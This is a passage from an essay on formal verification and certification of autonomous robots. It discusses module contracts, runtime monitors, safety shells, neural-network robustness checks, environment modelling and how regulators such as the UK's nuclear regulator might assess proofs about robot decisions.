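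Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and rational agents, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned methods typically scale better. Their report grew out of a 2024 workshop in which Dixon, Fisher and Dennis took part. Luckcuck (2021) explains in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that somebody has to write down the knowledge a symbolic system uses, and that learning suits tasks where people cannot easily describe how to reach a decision. Relying on symbolic methods to make a robot easier to verify can therefore limit what it can do.

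It is hard to judge from the verification literature how common learned decision-making is among working robots. Farrell and colleagues note that learned components are increasingly used, "particularly in perception and decision-making", but they list machine learning as "not central" in eight of their report's 11 case studies. Two more use it to interpret sonar or camera images, and in the last, a nuclear robot, the sector's requirements constrain its use. The report doesn't describe any of the 11 as leaving the choice of action to a learned model. However, the 11 include the Care-O-bot and the BERT 2 handover, both about a decade old, so the list is a better guide to what verification researchers have studied than to what companies are building.

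Luckcuck advises using symbolic methods for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, confining learning to functions such as vision, and designing the architecture so that a failure in a learned part does not spread. This is sensible for a nuclear plant, where a customer can insist on it. A manufacturer whose robot, trained end to end, folds laundry better than any rule-based rival has little reason to follow this advice unless someone requires it.

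### Contracts, monitors and safety shells

For robots that mix learned and symbolic parts, Dixon's talk presents a system of contracts. Each module has an assumption about its input, A(i), and a guarantee about its output, G(o), and must satisfy:

A(i) ⇒ ◇ G(o)

If a module's assumption holds, its guarantee eventually holds too. In Dixon's example, the module that chooses a route assumes that every plan it receives includes the goal location, and guarantees that it picks the shortest plan. One module's guarantee must imply the next module's assumption. Engineers can then check each module separately, testing a vision system whose workings they cannot see and using proof where they can read the logic.

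Contracts greatly reduce the amount of checking. Four modules with 1,000 states each have up to a trillion combined states, but engineers need to check only 4,000 if they take the modules one at a time. The contract for the learned module is the difficult part. Farrell and colleagues estimate that languages for specifying what a correct vision system does are 10 to 20 years away, and they leave open how to combine a proof about one module with test results about another. An end-to-end network has no internal modules to write contracts for.

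Runtime verification avoids both problems. A monitor checks the robot as it runs and reports when it breaks a formal specification, so it has to follow only one actual run, not search all possible ones. This works as easily for a neural network as for a set of rules. In one of the workshop's case studies, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, and their monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical arm also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

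After a failure is detected, something must still decide how to respond. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can report that the car no longer slows as fast as it should, but it cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. A monitor also depends on sensors, and one that shared BERT 2's pressure sensor would have accepted the same false readings.

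A safety shell goes further by blocking actions. It is a small component, simple enough to verify, that supervises a larger, unverified controller. Farrell and colleagues suggest using a rational agent as the shell, which would preserve part of the group's original method. They also describe "shields", which provably keep a learning system within safety rules written in temporal logic, during training and after deployment.

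This is the most convincing reply for end-to-end robots, because the size of the proof depends on the shell, not the network. But it gives up much of what the group set out to prove. A shell can stop a robot from doing something forbidden, but it cannot make the robot choose well among permitted actions, so a Care-O-bot that never mentioned the fridge would pass its checks. If engineers make the shell stricter, they may produce a system that Farrell and colleagues call "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". The shell also needs a safe action to fall back on. BERT 2 can keep hold of the table leg, but a drone low on fuel cannot just stop. To recognise a dangerous action, the shell also needs its own description of the surroundings, and Farrell and colleagues list correct and useful abstractions of the environment as an open challenge for shields.

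### Checking the network itself

Researchers can also verify some properties of neural networks directly. Luckcuck describes a typical property, which is that a network classifies two inputs the same way if they look identical to a person. To test this, an engineer takes an image, defines a small range of changes to its pixels, and has a tool calculate whether any change in that range alters the classification. The tools use constraint solvers or compute bounds on the network's possible outputs, and an annual competition compares them. In another of the workshop's case studies, researchers verified networks that interpret sonar for an underwater vehicle, along with parts of the control loop around them.

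This extends formal verification to components that the group's original method leaves out, but it does not reduce the work of checking. Farrell and colleagues list scalability and the narrow range of properties that the tools can express as current problems, and say that turning results about a network into guarantees about a whole robot remains unsolved. They also use an example to show why stability under small changes is not enough. A vehicle's network could classify a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus as a pedestrian crossing the road. If it did so for every slight variation of the image, it would pass the stability test despite being wrong every time.

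AI models can now write formal specifications, models and machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the labour that the Care-O-bot studies required. CRutoN automated one translation for one family of robots, and a capable AI model could plausibly write a new translator for each robot. A proof checker will reject any invalid step in a proof the AI wrote, but there is no such safeguard for the model of the robot or the requirement, because a model checker accepts whatever it is given. When people wrote a model that assumed the doorbell never rang, the checker confirmed four properties that failed once the doorbell could ring.

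### The world outside the model

None of these techniques removes the need to describe the robot's surroundings, though runtime monitors reduce it by observing what happens instead of predicting it. Engineers can restrict the modelled environment, as the earlier Care-O-bot model did, and prove more properties, but the real environment may not match the model. Or they can let every sensor change freely, as the later one did, which covers all the readings but makes many reasonable properties false, sometimes because of events as harmless as someone closing a fridge.

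Free sensors still cover only what the designers thought to include. Leahy and colleagues accept that modelling unknown parts of the environment is "inherently impossible", so designers must rely on what they expect could happen. The premise is therefore strongest for robots in confined settings. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit the surroundings as well as the software. They also acknowledge that formal methods may not always be the answer, and recommend first asking which questions these methods suit.

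Homes are harder to model, and the Care-O-bot was designed for them. Its model has a variable for whether the sofa is occupied but none for who or what is occupying it, so a large dog on the sofa might count as a person who wants to watch television.

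## What the proofs offer to regulators

A householder cannot practically check whether a robot's makers modelled the sofa properly. The argument's sixth premise is that this job falls to regulators, who can use a proof about a robot's decisions when they decide whether to approve it.

### Licences for people and for software

Cucco and colleagues, including Dixon, base their argument on how people trust professionals. Patients can rarely judge a doctor's decision, but they know that doctors need a licence. When software makes the decision, nobody is directly in control and there is no licence to rely on. They therefore want verification, and they say it is essential that a regulator certify the ethical requirements.

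Under this scheme, a regulator would approve the requirements and accept the evidence that the robot meets them. A proof helps mainly with the second task. For the first, Cucco and colleagues put regulators' rules ahead of manufacturers' codes. The scheme makes little sense unless those rules also override users' preferences. For example, if an owner tells her robot never to wake her, a model checker could find in advance that the instruction conflicts with a certified rule about fire alarms.

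In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) suggest looking at what the licence for a human job tests, then finding an equivalent test for software. The software test often has to take a different form. A written exam works for pilots because they cannot memorise every answer and have to reason about the subject, whereas a program could store all the answers without being able to apply them. The program would need tests in realistic scenarios, or proofs that certain properties always hold.

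The procedure also covers abilities that examiners take for granted and so never test. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, does not want to crash, and would notice if a wing fell off. Engineers have to write such things down for software, and the list has no obvious end. The analogy also helps less with work that nobody licenses, such as fetching drinks, which is much of what a robot butler does.

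### Standards written for people

The first challenge Dixon listed at the end of her 2020 talk is that researchers "need to work with regulators" on standards and routes to certification that suit autonomous systems better. She has done some of this work herself. Her home page, *Clare Dixon*, lists her as a current member of the British Standards Institution's robotics committee, AMT/010, and the University of Manchester's *Business engagement* page names her and Fisher as contributors. Her membership may have ended since, because the dated entries on her home page stop in 2021.

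Her talk cites three international safety standards. ISO 10218 (2011) covers industrial robots, and ISO 15066 (2016) supplements it for those that work alongside people. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile servants like the Care-O-bot. She does not cite BS 8611 (2016), a British standard that gives guidance on identifying the ethical harms a robot might cause and reducing the risk to an acceptable level. It had no ISO equivalent in 2020.

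Dixon says the properties she checks would ideally come from a specification or from standards like these. But these standards are written for people to interpret. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues call it "a hopeless task" to run today's translation tools on existing standards and expect a clean formal specification. For instance, guidance from the engineering body IEEE recommends that autonomous systems have a high level of transparency, and nobody can certify a robot against that recommendation as it stands.

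Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues ask regulators to state more exactly which rules a system must obey, what overall results it should achieve and what it must never do. Prohibitions are easy to leave out because human operators do not need to be told them. In one of their examples, a radiotherapy machine should never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. They also want regulators to state how much work a system must do. If a specification mentioned only collisions, an automated air traffic controller could satisfy it by grounding every aircraft.

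Certification standards for conventional software already allow for formal methods. A 2011 supplement to the main standards for aviation software explains how to use them, and IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends them for all but the least critical systems. Regulators would therefore need new standards for autonomous decisions, but not a new attitude to proof. Progress on those standards is slow. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues find existing standards poorly suited to robots that adapt, learn and work in open surroundings. They mention newer work, such as an IEEE standard on fail-safe design, but list broad regulatory acceptance as more than 20 years away.

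In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) call on regulators and policymakers to legislate for minimum standards of transparency and verification, and to enforce them. Better standards would achieve little if nobody could inspect the decisions of the robots being sold. Their recommendations come from a white paper that grew out of work with the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). They want developers to assess ethical hazards from the start, alongside safety and security, because problems such as hidden bias in training data are very hard to remove later. They also argue that autonomous software poses many of the same problems in every sector, so regulators should tackle them together.

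They accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions such as classifying an image, but hold that it is possible for high-level choices and should be "considered essential" there. A law based on this view would give the maker of an end-to-end laundry robot a reason to add a decision layer, or at least a safety shell. It could also keep an opaque robot off the market even if that robot had a better safety record than its transparent rivals, a drawback they do not discuss.

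The EU's AI Act is closer to the first half of this proposal than the second. According to Farrell and colleagues, transparency under the Act means that a system should allow appropriate traceability and explanation, and that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. A manufacturer could do all of this without proving anything about how the system behaves.

### Three layers, different evidence

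Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each. They keep the familiar split between control and decisions, but divide decisions into those that follow rules and those that require judgement when the rules do not fit. For a pilot, the three layers correspond to the skills of an autopilot, knowledge of the Rules of the Air, and airmanship. Applied to a home assistant such as the Care-O-bot, the scheme looks like this:

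| Layer | What it does in the home | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Moves around the house and controls the arm | Simulation, physical tests, mathematical analysis of the control system |
| Rules | Chooses actions in normal situations, such as announcing that the fridge is open | Model checking, theorem proving, runtime verification, tests |
| Principles | Decides when to depart from the rules or refuse a request | Model checking of the program that does the reasoning |

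The fridge-door proofs would give a regulator evidence about only one of the three layers, the rules layer. The robot that Dixon and colleagues checked had no principles layer, because fixed priorities settled every choice. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues expect later home robots to need a principles layer, because a robot whose owner asks for something that is a minor illegality must either refuse and quickly lose the owner's trust or agree and break the law.

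Proof matters most in the principles layer, because Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. For software without explicit ethical reasoning, they do suggest a test as part of their licensing procedure, using scenarios designed to raise ethical problems. An end-to-end robot would have to be tested this way, and a regulator would again be judging a sample of its behaviour.

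It is also unclear which regulator would receive the evidence. In 2020, according to Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, authorities treated some domestic assistants as industrial robots, some as medical devices and others as ordinary electromechanical equipment. Responsibility fell to local authorities in some places, including the UK, and to national ones in other countries.

### The nuclear inspection robot

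Nuclear sites suit the method better than homes do because they are controlled places and, in Britain, a specialist regulator oversees them. In one case study, Farrell and colleagues describe a small robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, that would routinely inspect areas containing radioactive material. It would take photographs for later analysis and spare people exposure to radiation.

ONR's regulations set goals without prescribing how to meet them. Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell concluded in *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2019) that these regulations did not appear to be hindering deployment. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless report in 2026 that the industry makes little use of AI, because it is hard to demonstrate that AI is safe for specific operations. Both findings can be true because goal-setting rules let an operator propose an autonomous robot but still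 require the operator to show that it is safe, which is difficult if nobody can fully analyse the software that controls it.

The proposed solution is a safety shell. Farrell and colleagues say that the safety system and the control system must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to be reliable. A fault in the navigation software should then leave the safety system working.

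Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built an architecture in which an intelligent control system handles routine operation and a safety system made up of separate, formally verifiable functions monitors it. They implemented one such function, a rational agent that stops the robot, and demonstrated the architecture on the Scout Mini. Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, give the requirement behind this function, which is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Farrell and colleagues list program model checking, runtime verification and simulation as the techniques applied to the case.

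A regulator can easily understand this stopping rule, which is much of its appeal. But a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, so whether it stops in time depends on its speed, its brakes and the delay in its sensors, none of which is specified in the rule. To approve the inspection, a regulator would also need evidence about the remaining hazards and about whether the robot gets its photographs. The rule is a reasonable place to begin, but it is much simpler than the ethical choices in the group's aircraft studies.

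### What a certificate covers

One objection is that a proof covers only a model of the machine that a regulator has to approve. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues agree that a model is necessarily incomplete, and say that engineers should validate its results against the actual environment. Program model checking, which Dennis and others used for the aircraft's ethical choices, removes part of the problem by analysing the decision program itself. Engineers no longer risk making mistakes when translating the program into a model, but they still have to model its surroundings.

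A certificate also provides less than the objection implies. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) points out that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. It means that the law can treat a system as "safe enough" and its risk as acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. A proof can contribute to that judgement without settling it.

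Proofs could contribute a lot where failures must be extremely rare. Fisher, Collins and colleagues cite a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A proof can rule out certain wrong decisions without any flying, but it cannot show that an aircraft meets the required failure rate, because that rate also depends on sensors, engines and weather.

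Regulators may also lack the skill to judge a proof. Model checkers make this harder in one respect, since they usually report only that a property holds, without an argument anyone could follow. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues list trust in the tools as an unsolved problem for regulators, and ask how far the tools can be verified.

Specialists can check the tool without repeating the work for every robot, but judging the specification is harder to delegate. A regulator who accepted the tool's result without examining the formulas would miss, for example, that the unmanned aircraft's four properties do not quite guarantee that it chooses the least bad plan.

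The group has tried to bring its expertise to government. Fisher's home page, *Michael Fisher*, describes a 40% secondment to advise the UK government on robotics and autonomous systems. This helps, but regulators also have to decide when a proof is the wrong evidence to ask for, and for that they will need advisers who did not develop the method.

### Approval that has to last

A certificate can also go out of date. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain that current certification often assumes that engineers can identify the hazards in advance and that these will not change during the system's life. These assumptions fail for autonomous robots when parts wear out, surroundings change or the software learns. The Care-O-bot let householders add behaviours, so its decision rules could change as soon as it was delivered.

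They propose that a robot should keep checking whether it is still within the limits under which the regulator approved it. They call this self-certification, although the robot does not renew its own certificate. The check uses two models. A safety model, which engineers derive from the original safety case, records the assumptions and limits behind the approval. A self model describes how each component should behave.

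In one example, a sensor should report 20 times a second. If the rate falls to 10, the decision-making agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned, and then ignore it, change the mission or notify the operator. Wrong data that arrives on time is harder to catch, because the agent needs a description of what the data should look like.

Farrell and colleagues go further and call for continuing assurance, in which results from monitors and tests update the safety case throughout the robot's life. This suits autonomous robots much better than a single approval, but it makes the regulator's decision an ongoing commitment. The regulator would have to decide in advance which changes a robot may absorb without a new examination, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. A monitor could then apply that decision. The safety model also contains only the assumptions that somebody recorded.

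### Relying on the user

Certification is demanding, but an experiment that Dixon describes in her 2020 talk gives regulators some reason to doubt that they can instead leave users to notice when a robot is unreliable and stop relying on it. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire asked 40 people to carry out a task with a robot in the group's test house. The robot appeared faulty in one scenario but not in the other. The results suggested that errors made people see the robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but this did not seem to affect whether they followed its instructions. Their willingness to do so appeared to depend on the task, particularly on whether its effects were irrevocable.

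People who see that a robot is faulty may therefore do what it tells them anyway, so their loss of trust is a poor substitute for checks before sale. But with only 40 participants, the experiment cannot rule out that visible faults have a moderate effect on obedience. The participants were also in a university's test house, where they may have assumed that nothing seriously bad could happen. They still seem to have used some judgement, since their obedience was influenced by whether an action's effects could be undone.

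The experiment also does not show that certification would lead people to rely on robots more sensibly. Dixon lists both excessive trust and lack of trust among the open problems, and an official certificate could make excessive trust worse if buyers took a proof about the robot's decisions as a guarantee about the whole machine.
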